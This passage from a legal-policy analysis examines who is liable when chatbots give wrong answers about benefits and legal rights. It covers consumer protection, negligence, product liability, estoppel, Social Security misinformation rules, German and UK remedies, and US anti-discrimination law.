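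The suits against OpenAI are much broader. On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated complaints. They mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful, especially to children, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The alleged harms include encouraging suicide and giving dangerous medical advice. Florida had filed a similar suit in June. Texas alleges that the company broke consumer protection laws with a chatbot that often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. California sued in November, alleging that OpenAI made deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in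 new lawsuit* (2026).

None of the allegations in these accounts concerns an answer about legal rights or public benefits. The closest is poor tax advice, which Bernard and Hendrix list among the financial harms. The October complaints accuse OpenAI of falsely presenting ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable", a more general allegation that could matter more for answers about law and benefits. Companies often defend such language as puffery, a boast too vague for any reasonable buyer to rely on. If a court instead decided that "reliable" is a factual claim, OpenAI would need evidence for it, and that evidence would probably have to cover the subjects people regularly ask about. So far the suits show only that attorneys general believe the general statutes cover chatbots.

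### The FTC's proposal on correcting bias

The FTC has proposed a policy that could make some corrections to unequal answers risky for developers. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to an AI model's "truthful outputs". The explanation was due in March 2026, but the FTC did not publish its proposal until July 1. It took comments until July 31 and does not appear to have issued a final version by early December.

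The FTC's proposal is based on the premise that AI companies have told users, expressly or by implication, that their systems aim for accurate answers. A company may therefore be deceiving users if it secretly steers its system towards another goal. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) quotes the agency's example of a developer that distorts factual answers to correct what it sees as "historical injustices" in the facts. Ordinary hallucinations are not in themselves a violation, but misstating how often they happen may be.

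A company can avoid the problem by disclosing its aims, but a sentence "buried in terms of service" may not be enough. Obeying a state law is no excuse. The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) mentions Colorado's AI law, which the agency fears could push companies to alter answers to avoid liability for discriminatory results.

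Under the FTC's reasoning, much depends on how a developer corrects the bias. In the earlier example, a chatbot wrongly turned away 3% of eligible people in Group A and 7% in Group B. Reducing Group B's rate to 3% makes the answers more equal and more accurate, and nothing in the FTC's reasoning counts against it. Raising Group A's rate to 7% would also make the groups equal, but only by giving more people false answers. Telling ineligible members of Group B that they qualify, to make up for past discrimination, is close to the agency's own example. Developers can mostly avoid this risk by measuring errors against correct answers. This is harder for questions with no agreed answer, such as how much notice is reasonable before a landlord enters a home.

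In a comment to the FTC, *AI Policy Statement, Matter No. P264200* (2026), the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law and eight other organisations urge the agency to withdraw the proposal. Fentonmiller (2026), in *The FTC's National Nanny Returns*, objects that the proposal does not identify "a single false advertisement or deceived consumer" and ignores Supreme Court decisions on free speech. The International Center for Law & Economics, another critic, knows of no state AI law that makes it impossible to obey both it and the FTC Act.

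Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, points out that the proposal covers claims about a model and not the model's own answers. A company may sell a politically slanted chatbot as long as it does not claim or imply that the chatbot is neutral. Moriarty also doubts that the FTC can treat merely offering a chatbot as an implied promise of neutrality, because the agency rejected a similar argument in *International Harvester*, where staff had argued that selling a product implied that it was reasonably safe. If the FTC's theory did succeed, it would apply well beyond politics. Offering a chatbot would imply a claim about its accuracy, so sellers would need evidence for that claim even if they said nothing about accuracy.

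### When a chatbot's answer is careless

Advertising law offers little help to someone who never saw an advertisement but got a wrong answer. That person's best claim is often negligent misrepresentation, a branch of negligence law that covers careless false statements. The best-known chatbot case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided in February 2024.

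Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. He asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, the airline's discount for people travelling because of a death in the family. It told him he could travel first and apply for the discount within 90 days of the date on his ticket. The reply linked to a page with the correct rule, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt paid full fare to fly from Vancouver to Toronto and back, and Air Canada then refused to refund the difference.

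Moffatt had to prove five things. The table compares his case with the SNAP example, in which a parent asks a general chatbot about food assistance and gets a false "no".

| What the person must prove | Moffatt | The parent asking about SNAP |
|---|---|---|
| The company owed a duty of care | Yes, as an airline dealing with its customer | Uncertain, because the company has no role in SNAP |
| The statement was false or misleading | Yes, the discount had to be requested before travel | Yes, the family qualifies for about $435 a month |
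| The company was careless | Yes, it had not taken reasonable care over accuracy | Depends on what testing a careful developer would do |
| The person reasonably relied on it | Yes, he had no reason to doubt the answer | Disputed if the chatbot warned that it makes mistakes |
| The reliance caused a loss | Yes, he paid more than the discounted fare | Only if the parent would otherwise have applied |

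Air Canada argued that it was not responsible for what its agents or representatives told customers, including the chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and called it "a remarkable submission". It found the airline responsible for the chatbot's answers because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It also rejected the argument that Moffatt should have followed the link, reasoning that customers should not have to check one part of a website against another. It awarded him 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

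The decision carries limited weight elsewhere. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts. Air Canada also offered little evidence about how it had checked the chatbot. Moffatt asked his question weeks before the release of ChatGPT, so the tribunal did not have to consider how much care is reasonable for a model whose answers vary. He had also kept a screenshot, which many users would not think to do.

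US courts are also generally reluctant to award compensation for purely financial losses caused by negligence. Many follow a rule that covers false information supplied to guide people "in their business transactions". That describes someone deciding whether to pay an invoice much better than a parent deciding whether to apply for food assistance.

### When a disclaimer works

A disclaimer can defeat a negligence claim by making it unreasonable to rely on the answer. The classic example is *Hedley Byrne v. Heller*, which the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, decided in 1963. An advertising agency asked a bank about a client's finances, and the bank gave a favourable reply "without responsibility". The client failed and the agency lost about £17,000. The judges accepted that a bank could be liable for a careless statement, but held that the disclaimer protected the bank in this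 case.

A disclaimer also helped OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a 2025 defamation case in Georgia. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. The court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong. He had also checked the story and never believed it, so the case is a poor guide to claims by users who believed an answer and acted on it.

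In *Smith v. Eric S. Bush* (1989), the House of Lords held that a surveyor could not rely on a disclaimer after he carelessly reported that a modest house needed no essential repairs. Its chimney later collapsed. UK law required the disclaimer to be reasonable, and the judges considered, among other things, whether the buyer could realistically have got advice elsewhere, how difficult the surveyor's task was, and who could better bear the loss. If a court applied the same test to a chatbot, the difficulty of benefit rules and the fact that the service is free would favour the company, but the user's lack of any affordable alternative and the company's ability to insure against claims would count against it.

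A standing notice that a chatbot can make mistakes covers every subject equally, from recipes to evictions, and users soon stop noticing it. It is also hard to reconcile with advertising that calls the product reliable. Next to a benefits answer, the company could instead tell users that only the agency can decide and that they can still apply. This would protect the company better and might keep the person from missing out on benefits.

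### Unfair practices in the EU and the UK

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits misleading claims and omissions that are likely to change an average consumer's decision about a product. Like the FTC, European authorities and courts can demand evidence for a factual claim and can treat the claim as false if the company has none. The directive takes account of groups that are especially vulnerable to a practice because of age, illness or credulity, if the company could have foreseen the effect on them.

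A single wrong answer to a customer can be a misleading practice under EU consumer law. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case involving UPC, a Hungarian cable company that had given a customer the wrong end date for a billing period. He arranged to cancel on that date and ended up paying two providers for a few days. The court held that this was a misleading practice even though the mistake was unintentional, affected one person, and concerned something he could have found out for himself.

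On that reasoning, the answer Air Canada's chatbot gave would probably have breached the directive. It is doubtful whether the directive covers a general chatbot's wrong answer about housing benefit. UPC misinformed its customer about its own service, whereas a person asking about housing benefit is deciding whether to apply to the state, which is not a decision about the company's product. The directive does clearly cover advertising that calls the chatbot accurate.

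The UK replaced its version of these rules in April 2025 with similar ones in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. The main change is that the Competition and Markets Authority can now decide that a company has broken the rules and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without first going to court.

### Why product liability covers software but not lost benefits

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were not careless, and it expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Companies cannot exclude this liability by contract or disclaimer. Courts can order manufacturers to disclose evidence and can sometimes presume that a product was defective.

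None of this will help most people who get a wrong answer about law or benefits. The directive compensates for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. According to its preamble, purely financial loss and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves. A tenant may therefore have a claim if a chatbot's fault destroys their family photographs, but not if it wrongly tells them they are ineligible for housing benefit and they lose a year of payments. The UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987 also excludes purely financial loss.

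The restriction is a compromise. Because manufacturers must pay even when they weren't careless, lawmakers limited the kinds of harm covered and left financial losses to contract and negligence law. Otherwise, one fault in a widely used program could lead to an almost unlimited number of claims. But the danger with a benefits chatbot is that a single fault could cause many people to lose money.

Even someone with a qualifying injury, such as a depressive illness after a wrongful eviction, could face the objection that information, not a product, caused the harm. In 2021 the Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper's health tip that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader suffered a toxic skin reaction, but the court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive's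 preamble also excludes information as such. A chatbot differs from a newspaper because the software itself produces the wrong advice, and courts have not yet decided whether that makes the software defective.

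## Wrong answers from a government: fair procedure and reliance

Consumer law applies to companies that sell chatbots, but a government agency that answers questions about its own benefits is usually not selling anything. People it misleads have to turn to administrative law, which protects them poorly when the agency has only given them a wrong answer, though it protects them well against a wrong decision.

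### What a formal refusal sets off

The US Constitution forbids the government from taking a person's property without due process of law, which means fair procedure. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court applied this to New York City residents whose welfare payments had stopped before they could contest the decision. The Court treated a benefit as something close to property when a statute guaranteed it to everyone who qualified. Before stopping payments, the city had to notify recipients of its reasons and give them a hearing before an impartial official, where they could speak and question witnesses.

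The government can end some benefits without first holding a hearing. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), George Eldridge had lost his Social Security disability benefits on the basis of written evidence. The Court set out three factors that judges still weigh when they decide how much procedure someone is due: how much the person stands to lose, how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake that an extra safeguard would prevent, and how much of a burden that safeguard would be for the government. Eldridge lost because disability benefits do not depend on financial need, medical reports are fairly reliable evidence, and he could still have a full hearing later, with back payments if he won.

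A benefits chatbot would do badly on the first two factors. A family can lose thousands of dollars, and the agency may not know how often the chatbot is wrong. In *Evaluation as Due Process*, Ho, Martin and colleagues (2025) argue that agencies cannot judge the risk of error without measuring it, so evaluating such systems is part of due process.

That argument is strong when software makes or shapes decisions. It is harder to apply to chatbots that only answer questions, because courts weigh the three factors only if the government has deprived someone of something. A parent who is told "you do not qualify" still has the same legal right to food assistance as before. The Supreme Court has never decided whether first-time applicants have a constitutionally protected interest in benefits, although several appeals courts have held that they do.

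Federal rules give SNAP applicants notice and a hearing whether or not the Constitution requires it. But these protections start with an application.

| | The agency refuses a SNAP application | A chatbot answers "you do not qualify" |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the agency | Normally 30 days from the application | None |
| Written notice with reasons | Required | Not required |
| Appeal | A hearing, if the person asks within 90 days | Nothing to appeal |
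| Start of benefits if the "no" was wrong | Date of the original application | Date the person eventually applies |

The last row can matter most. Suppose the parent in the SNAP example, who qualifies for $435 a month, asks about food assistance on March 1. If the parent applies that day, is wrongly refused and wins an appeal in September, the family gets six months of back payments, or $2,610. If a chatbot wrongly says the family doesn't qualify and the parent first applies on September 1, the family generally gets nothing for those months.

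### The right to apply

People may apply for benefits no matter what anyone has told them about their chances. A SNAP office must accept an application on the day someone makes contact, even if the form contains only a name, an address and a signature. If people call or visit and show interest in the programme, or mention problems that suggest they are short of food, staff must encourage them to apply that day. Medicaid agencies must let anyone apply without delay and must explain the eligibility rules in plain language to anyone who asks.

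Courts have enforced these duties against agencies that discouraged people from applying. In the late 1990s, New York City turned some welfare offices into "job centers", where staff sent people away without letting them apply for food stamps or Medicaid, sometimes after giving them false information. In *Reynolds v. Giuliani* (1999), a federal judge ordered the city to let people apply on their first visit.

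A chatbot that wrongly tells someone they don't qualify resembles the staff in those New York offices. But the staff blocked applications, and someone who gets a wrong answer next to a working "apply" button can still apply. An online screening tool that opened the application form only for people it judged eligible would be much closer to the New York practice.

SNAP rules require agencies to encourage people who visit or phone to apply, but do not mention people who ask through a website. An agency could still serve the rule's purpose by having its chatbot offer the application form after every answer, even when it tells someone they don't qualify. All of these duties bind only agencies, so OpenAI owes none of them when ChatGPT answers the same question.

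### When an official gives the wrong answer

Estoppel is a rule that stops a party from going back on a statement that someone else reasonably relied on. It can sometimes help a person misled by a private company, but it almost never works against the US government.

The facts of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Schweiker v. Hansen* (1981) closely resemble a chatbot wrongly telling someone they are ineligible. In June 1974 a divorced mother named Hansen spent about 15 minutes asking Don Connelly, a Social Security field representative, whether she could get mother's insurance benefits. He said she could not because she had been divorced when her former husband died, although Congress had changed the law a year and a half earlier. Under the agency's manual, staff were supposed to recommend a written application to anyone who was unsure, but Connelly did not. Hansen learned she was eligible in May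 1975 and applied. The law allowed only 12 months of back payments, counted from the application, so applying a year late cost her a year of benefits.

The Court ruled against her without hearing oral argument. Congress had required people to file an application before they could be paid, and the majority held that courts must respect such conditions on public money. The manual was an internal handbook with no legal force. Connelly's mistake also did not amount to "affirmative misconduct", and in the majority's view Hansen could have corrected its effects at any time.

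Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting, replied that people who don't know the rules will naturally give great weight to what an official tells them. An older case, *Leimbach v. Califano*, supports him. Officials told a father in 1968 that his children were ineligible for benefits. He asked again several times, as late as 1972, and always got the same answer. In 1975 he learned from a newspaper article that they qualified, but the agency backdated the benefits only to June 1974, so he lost almost six years of payments. Asking again does little to protect people when every official misunderstands the same rule, or when the second answer comes from the same chatbot.

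The U.S. Supreme Court's *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990) concerned a man who was wrongly led to believe that he could work overtime without losing his pension. Charles Richmond, a former Navy welder with impaired eyesight, received a disability pension and drove a school bus part time. Before working overtime in 1986, he asked a Navy personnel specialist how much he could earn without losing the pension. The specialist described a rule that Congress had replaced in 1982 and gave him an official form that was also out of date. Under the old rule, he would have lost the pension only if he earned too much two years in a row, but Congress had reduced that to a single year. He earned $19,936 and lost six months of payments, worth $3,993.

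The Constitution allows money to leave the Treasury only when a statute authorises it. The Court held that an official's mistake could not authorise a payment that Congress had refused, however unfair the result. It left open whether estoppel could ever succeed against the government in cases without such a payment, but noted that it had reversed every finding of estoppel it had reviewed. OPM has since cited the ruling to deny a claim about annual leave.

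Hansen had the stronger case because she met every condition except the written application. Congress intended people in her position to be paid, whereas the statute in Richmond's case denied payment to everyone who earned as much as he did. Neither could have sued for negligence instead, because the Federal Tort Claims Act lets people seek compensation for many careless acts by federal employees but excludes misrepresentation. Jake Moffatt, who recovered part of his fare from Air Canada, could not have brought the same claim against a federal agency.

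States run SNAP and Medicaid day to day, and their courts apply their own estoppel rules. Most of these courts are also reluctant to use estoppel when public money is at stake.

### When Social Security can backdate an application

In 1989 Congress fixed the problem Hansen had faced, but only for Social Security and for Supplemental Security Income (SSI), which supports elderly and disabled people with little money. If misinformation from the Social Security Administration stopped someone from applying, the agency can treat a later application as if the person had filed it on the day of the wrong answer. If the person did not yet meet the other conditions on that day, the application counts from the day they met them.

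The Social Security Administration's *Deemed Filing Date Based on Misinformation* gives the example of Mrs. Smith, a widow who asks about benefits at 60. An employee wrongly tells her that she must be 62, so she waits two years. If her benefit at 60 would have been $1,200 a month, backdating her application is worth $28,800. Staff instructions also let her choose a later starting month, which she may prefer because widows who start at 60 get a lower monthly payment than those who start at 62.

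To use the rule, a person must show all of the following:

- They asked the agency about their own eligibility, or that of someone on whose behalf they could apply.
- An employee, acting officially, gave an answer that was incorrect, misleading or incomplete in view of the facts the employee knew or should have known.
- They did not apply because of that answer.
- An application has since reached the agency.

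The agency's answer can be spoken or written, and people can raise the issue at any time. They can appeal if the agency rejects their claim. The best evidence is a letter from the agency or its record of the call. A person's word alone is not enough, but a neighbour who came to the office with them can support their account.

The Social Security Administration's standard for doubtful cases is unclear. In *Deemed Application Date Based on Misinformation* (1994), the agency promised to resolve reasonable doubt in the claimant's favour if the claimant's story was credible, other evidence supported it and nothing contradicted it. Its staff instructions, *Misinformation* (2023), favour the claimant "unless there is reasonable doubt", which seems less generous.

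### Whether a chatbot counts as an employee

Social Security introduced an AI phone bot on its national helpline in April 2025. That September, automated service handled 1.6 million of about 5.1 million calls, according to AARP's *How AI Is Changing Social Security Customer Service*. In about 25 test calls by AARP, which represents older Americans, the bot sometimes could not answer basic questions about benefits for spouses and survivors, and sometimes confused retirement benefits with SSI. The sample was small and unscientific, but former officials told reporters that the agency had tested such a bot under President Biden and judged it not ready, according to KFF Health News' *Social Security Praises Its New Chatbot*.

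If the bot had told Mrs. Smith to wait until 62, the wording of the statute would be against her, because it covers misinformation from "any officer or employee" of the agency, and a bot is neither. The staff instructions also exclude pamphlets and general information on the agency's website. A former official told KFF Health News that the bot gave standard answers to common questions, without adapting them to individual callers. Such answers closely resemble the information in a pamphlet.

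Mrs. Smith's best argument would come from the same instructions, which count misinformation even from State Department employees abroad because they "stand in the place of SSA employees". She could argue that a bot answering the agency's own helpline does too. The comparison is stronger if the bot asks for a caller's age and marital status and uses them in its answer, as an employee would. Ho and colleagues make a related point about state agencies, where chatbots blur the distinction between general guidance and advice on one person's claim.

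The instructions do not mention chatbots, and the literal reading is probably the safer prediction. Under that reading, oddly, whether Mrs. Smith recovered two years of benefits would depend on whether the helpline had connected her to a person.

Someone who receives too much money because of a wrong answer may be better protected. Social Security can waive repayment for people who were not at fault, which under its rules includes people who relied on wrong information about the law from "an official source" within the agency. A chatbot fits that phrase much more easily than it fits "officer or employee". SNAP is stricter and generally requires households to repay an overpayment even when the agency caused it.

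### Germany's duty to advise

In Germany, section 14 of the first book of the Social Code entitles everyone to advice on their rights and duties from the agency responsible for a social benefit. Courts have extended this to some cases in which the person hasn't asked for it. An official who is handling someone's case and can see that they are missing an obvious option must mention it.

If the agency fails in this duty, the person can claim to be put in the position they would have been in with correct advice. The Federal Social Court developed this claim, known as the *Herstellungsanspruch*, through its decisions. The person must show that the agency breached a duty to advise or inform them, that the breach caused the loss, and that the agency can lawfully repair it. They don't have to prove that anyone was careless.

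An agency can lawfully treat a late application as if it had arrived on time, so Hansen would probably have recovered her lost year of benefits. Leimbach would have recovered only part of his six years, because German courts generally limit back payments to four. Richmond would still have lost because he had earned too much, and the claim can repair a missed application but cannot change facts such as earnings.

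People whose loss cannot be repaired in this way can sue for damages, but must prove fault. In 2018 Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard the case of a disabled man whose mother had applied for basic income support on his behalf. The welfare office had not mentioned that he might qualify for a disability pension, and he sued for about €50,000. The court held that the office should have alerted his mother to the need for pension advice, and sent the case back to a lower court.

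A chatbot's wrong answer would fit the German claim more easily than the American rule, because the German claim depends on whether the agency did its duty, not on whether an employee gave the answer. An agency might still argue that its chatbot offers only general information, not advice on particular cases.

### Promises and complaints in the UK

Under the English doctrine of legitimate expectation, a court may hold a public body to a clear and unqualified promise unless a strong enough public interest justifies breaking it. In *Coughlan* (1999), a health authority had promised a severely disabled woman that she could live in a particular care facility for as long as she chose. The Court of Appeal did not let the authority close the facility.

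This helps little with a false "no", because "you do not qualify" is not a promise. It helps more with a false "yes", but courts will not usually order a payment that a statute forbids. They also expect the person to have disclosed all the relevant facts, which chatbot users often fail to do because they don't know which facts matter.

A more practical route is to complain of maladministration, meaning poor administration that causes an injustice. The Department for Work and Pensions, which runs most UK benefits, can make discretionary payments to people who lost benefits because of its mistakes. If it refuses, they can ask their member of parliament to refer the complaint to the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman. The ombudsman can examine the whole department's conduct, so it should matter less whether the wrong answer came from an official or a chatbot.

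However, the ombudsman can only recommend compensation. In March 2024 it recommended payments of £1,000 to £2,950 for women whom the department had told too late about increases in their state pension age. The government accepted that the department had made mistakes but refused in December 2024 to set up a compensation scheme.

Britain had a rule like Social Security's for some older benefits. A claim could be backdated by up to three months if information from an officer had led the person to believe it would fail. Universal Credit allows backdating of only one month, and wrong official advice is not a permitted reason.

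### How simple explanations go wrong

An agency's effort to explain the law clearly can also lead to wrong answers. Two US law professors studied the automated guidance of every federal agency between 2019 and 2023 (Blank and Osofsky, 2025, *Simplexity in Automated Legal Guidance*). They focused on Emma, the immigration service's chatbot, and the Interactive Tax Assistant, an online tool from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency.

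Blank and Osofsky use the word "simplexity" for explanations that present complex law as though it were simple, by leaving out exceptions or turning a flexible standard into a firm rule. A SNAP tool that asked only about household size and gross income would do this. Its answers would be right for many people, but it would wrongly turn away some 62-year-olds, who are exempt from the gross income test.

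The tax tool made mistakes of this kind on common questions about work clothes, medical expenses and charitable gifts, according to Procedurally Taxing's *Issues with Automated Guidance* (2021), which summarises the professors' earlier work. The tool asked too few questions and left out some legal conditions. Such errors can lead people to give up a deduction they are entitled to, or to claim one they are not entitled to.

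A printed guide can oversimplify too, but its readers can see that the agency wrote it for everyone, and it often lists exceptions. A tool that collects a person's details and immediately replies seems to have considered their case. An accountant may find a mistake in the answer, so people who cannot afford an accountant are more likely to act on it.

How agencies run these tools adds to the problem. Typically only two or three employees build and maintain a tool that millions of people use, and the agency's lawyers often know little about it, according to UNC School of Law's *Automated Government Systems Help Millions Access Legal Guidance, but Accuracy Concerns Remain* (2025). Agencies mostly judge a tool by user satisfaction and by how often it replies "I don't know". A tool scores better on both measures if it gives a definite answer, even when the law is uncertain.

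Osofsky still considers automated tools a great way to answer basic questions, such as whether someone who lived in the United States for part of the year must file a tax return. Few people could find that answer in the tax code. The research ended before most agencies had tried generative chatbots, which could ask about age, disability or housing costs before answering. Those questions would reduce the errors caused by missing facts but make the remaining errors more convincing.

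### What disclaimers do

The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal agency that recommends improvements to government procedure, commissioned Blank and Osofsky to study tools across the government and then adopted 20 of their recommendations. ACUS's *Automated Legal Guidance at Federal Agencies* (2022) advises agencies to correct errors promptly, publish a searchable record of changes, let users report mistakes, and connect them to a person when the tool cannot help.

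The advice on reliance is more cautious. Agencies should give users a written record of the conversation that shows the date and time. They should consider whether relying on the tool in good faith should protect users from a penalty, and announce their position prominently. An agency that reserves the right to depart from its tool's answers should tell users so, including in the written record.

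Blank and Osofsky wanted agencies to be bound by their tools, at least enough to protect people who reasonably relied on a wrong answer from penalties. ACUS did not adopt that proposal. It returned to the general subject in *Adoption of Recommendations* (2024), which covers guidance that agencies give to individuals and how far the public can rely on it.

Governments usually respond to the risk of wrong answers with disclaimers. The tax tool carries a notice that its answers are not the kind of written advice that can protect a taxpayer from penalties, and New York City added a warning to MyCity while keeping the chatbot online. Such notices have some justification in contract law, because a customer who dislikes one company's terms can often go to another, but a SNAP applicant has only one agency to deal with.

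A disclaimer also adds little to a federal agency's legal protection, since Hansen and Richmond lost even though the agencies had given no disclaimer. It serves mainly as a warning, and it works poorly if the agency gives people no easier way to get a dependable answer. Telling callers not to rely on a bot is of limited help if they cannot get past it. A Senate Finance Committee letter about the Social Security phone bot cites news reports that include a recording of a caller repeatedly asking for a live agent without success.

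### Whether agencies should stand by their chatbots

Fairness is the most obvious reason to make agencies honour their chatbots' answers. The agency wrote or administers the rules, chose the chatbot and invited people to use it. It can also test thousands of the chatbot's answers, which the people asking usually cannot check themselves. If the agency had to pay for errors, it would also have a reason to find them.

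Reliance on wrong advice also raises a problem of equality. A taxpayer who pays for expert advice that turns out to be wrong can often use it as a defence against penalties, but someone who relied on the tax agency's own free tool generally cannot.

One objection to letting chatbots bind the Treasury is that a software error could create a benefit that no legislature had approved. The cost could be enormous, because the same error might reach thousands of people. Some users would also try to manipulate the chatbot by rephrasing a question until they got the answer they wanted, then presenting it as official. Procedurally Taxing reports Blank and Osofsky's reply that people would still have to show that their reliance was reasonable. A full record of the conversation would reveal most attempts at manipulation.

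The Supreme Court also warned in *Richmond* that agencies worried about liability might give the public less information. In the earlier invented example, users lost half as much to the chatbot's false "no"s as they would have lost by relying on friends and guesswork, so an agency that shut the chatbot down to avoid paying for those errors would leave users worse off.

There is some evidence that agencies would not react so drastically. Social Security has had to correct the effects of its employees' misinformation for more than 35 years, and it still answers millions of calls a month. Some agencies could not stop answering questions in any case. *Automated Legal Guidance* (Blank and Osofsky, 2025) points out that many have a duty to explain the law as well as enforce it. But the Social Security rule is a modest burden. The agency expected only about 1,000 claims a year when it issued the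 regulation in 1994, and a wider rule for chatbots might produce far more.

Much of the disagreement disappears if the law treats a false "no" differently from a false "yes". Backdating an application after a false "no" pays people only the statutory benefit they would have received if the chatbot had answered correctly, so the objection about public money is weak. The objection is strong for a false "yes", because honouring it pays people who do not qualify. Waiving penalties, and sometimes repayment, would protect those people from the worst consequences without creating a new benefit.

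Blank and Osofsky's proposal on penalties would therefore help a taxpayer who claimed too much, but not a parent who never applied for SNAP. That parent needs a rule that backdates benefit claims, and a dated record of the conversation to prove what the chatbot answered. Congress could write such a rule for every federal benefit. Social Security might be able to act without Congress. It already counts State Department employees as its own under an instruction to its staff, and it could try to do the same for its phone bot.

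## When unequal answers are unlawful discrimination

The rules on official misinformation are the same no matter who gets the wrong answer. Discrimination law can apply when one group gets worse answers than another, but only to some providers and some kinds of inequality.

Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of their group, while disparate impact means a neutral practice harms one group more. The UK and EU terms are direct and indirect discrimination. A provider can usually justify indirect discrimination if the practice is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim, but can rarely justify direct discrimination.

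Three cases show how the two ideas apply to chatbots:

- A user mentions being Black, and the model becomes more likely to answer that they don't qualify for food assistance.
- A user asks in African American Vernacular English and gets a different answer from someone who asks the same thing in standard English.
- The model is less accurate in Spanish than in English, whoever is asking.

The first case looks like disparate treatment. The second is more likely to be disparate impact, because the model reacts to wording that Black people use more often but that many white people could also use. It would be disparate treatment if someone had deliberately used dialect as a proxy for race. The Spanish case is also disparate impact, because language is closely linked to national origin but is not the same thing.

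Even the first case is uncertain in the United States, where disparate treatment generally requires intent. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a government must have acted because of the effect on a group, and that knowing about the effect is not enough. A model has no intent in the legal sense, so a court would look at the intent of the people who run it. An agency has chosen to use race if it puts each applicant's race into the prompt, but not if users mention their race without being asked, unless the agency learns that the answers differ and keeps using the model because they do.

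### Whom US law covers

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money. Recipients include state and local agencies and non-profits, according to the National Law Review's *Justice Department Erases Disparate Impact Liability from Title VI Enforcement Regulations* (2025). Title VI therefore covers a state SNAP agency's chatbot, and probably an assistant that a federally funded non-profit gives its caseworkers.

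SNAP's own rules cover discrimination based on sex, which Title VI does not, as well as age, disability, religion and political beliefs. But they protect an "applicant or participant", and a parent who asks a chatbot about SNAP and never applies may be neither.

The Constitution's guarantee of equal protection binds every level of government. It therefore applies to the Social Security Administration, which Title VI does not cover because it is a federal agency and not a recipient of federal aid. But an equal protection violation also requires intent to discriminate. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court upheld a written test for police recruits in Washington, D.C., even though Black applicants failed it about four times as often as white ones.

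Disability law is more demanding. The Americans with Disabilities Act covers state and local agencies whether or not they receive federal money, and section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act covers federal agencies and recipients of federal money. All of these organizations must make reasonable changes for disabled people and communicate with them as effectively as with others. They can violate these duties without meaning to exclude anyone. Offering a chatbot that a blind person's screen reader cannot read would probably break these rules.

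A chatbot that often omits SNAP's exemptions for disabled people is a harder case. In *Alexander v. Choate* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed Tennessee to cut the hospital days Medicaid covered from 20 a year to 14, even though about 27% of disabled patients needed more than 14 days, compared with 8% of other patients. The Court reasoned that disabled people still had meaningful access to the same 14 days. A disabled person could argue that a wrong answer about eligibility denies access to the whole benefit.

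### Sandoval and the federal retreat

For decades, people who could not prove intentional discrimination could in some cases rely on federal regulations, which prohibited recipients of federal funding from using methods that had a discriminatory effect. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the US Supreme Court ended individuals' ability to sue to enforce those regulations.

Alabama's public safety department received federal money and gave its driving licence tests only in English. Martha Sandoval sued on behalf of people who didn't speak English, and two lower courts ruled for her. The Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four, without deciding whether the English-only policy was discriminatory. It reasoned that individuals may sue to enforce Title VI, but that Title VI prohibits only intentional discrimination. Regulations under Title VI also forbade some conduct that the statute allows,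 but the right to sue under the statute did not cover those additional prohibitions, which only the federal government could enforce.

The government has now largely given up that role. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. In December the Department of Justice (2025) removed this liability from its Title VI regulations and said it would no longer pursue such cases against recipients of its funds. The departments that matter most for benefits made the same change in 2026. The Department of Agriculture, which funds SNAP, did so in June, according to PolicyRisk's *USDA Ends Unintentional Discrimination Penalties Overnight* (2026). HR Dive reported that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which funds Medicaid, and the Department of Labor followed in July.

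The Department of Justice argues that the old rules exceeded the statute and pushed recipients to treat people differently by race to even out results. It also objects that a recipient might not know about an unintended disparity "without investigation" and so would have to pay for an impact analysis. The first argument has strong support in *Sandoval*, which described the regulations as in "considerable tension" with earlier rulings. The second is weaker for chatbots, because an agency should check for false "no" answers anyway and can correct them without racial preferences.

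Test results can still matter legally, because HHS will consider statistical disparities, along with other evidence, when it investigates intentional discrimination. Pillsbury's *US DOJ Rescinds Disparate Impact Rule* points out that the Justice Department's change is hard to reconcile with the attorney general's July 2025 guidance, which advised recipients to evaluate the racial impact of neutral criteria. An agency that finds a gap and ignores it would be in a worse legal position than one that corrects it, but an agency that never tests for gaps faces little risk under Title VI.

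The change could be reversed. The Justice Department and HHS acted without first inviting public comment. Civil rights and education groups argue that the Education Department's similar rule was improper for that reason, according to Education Week (2026).

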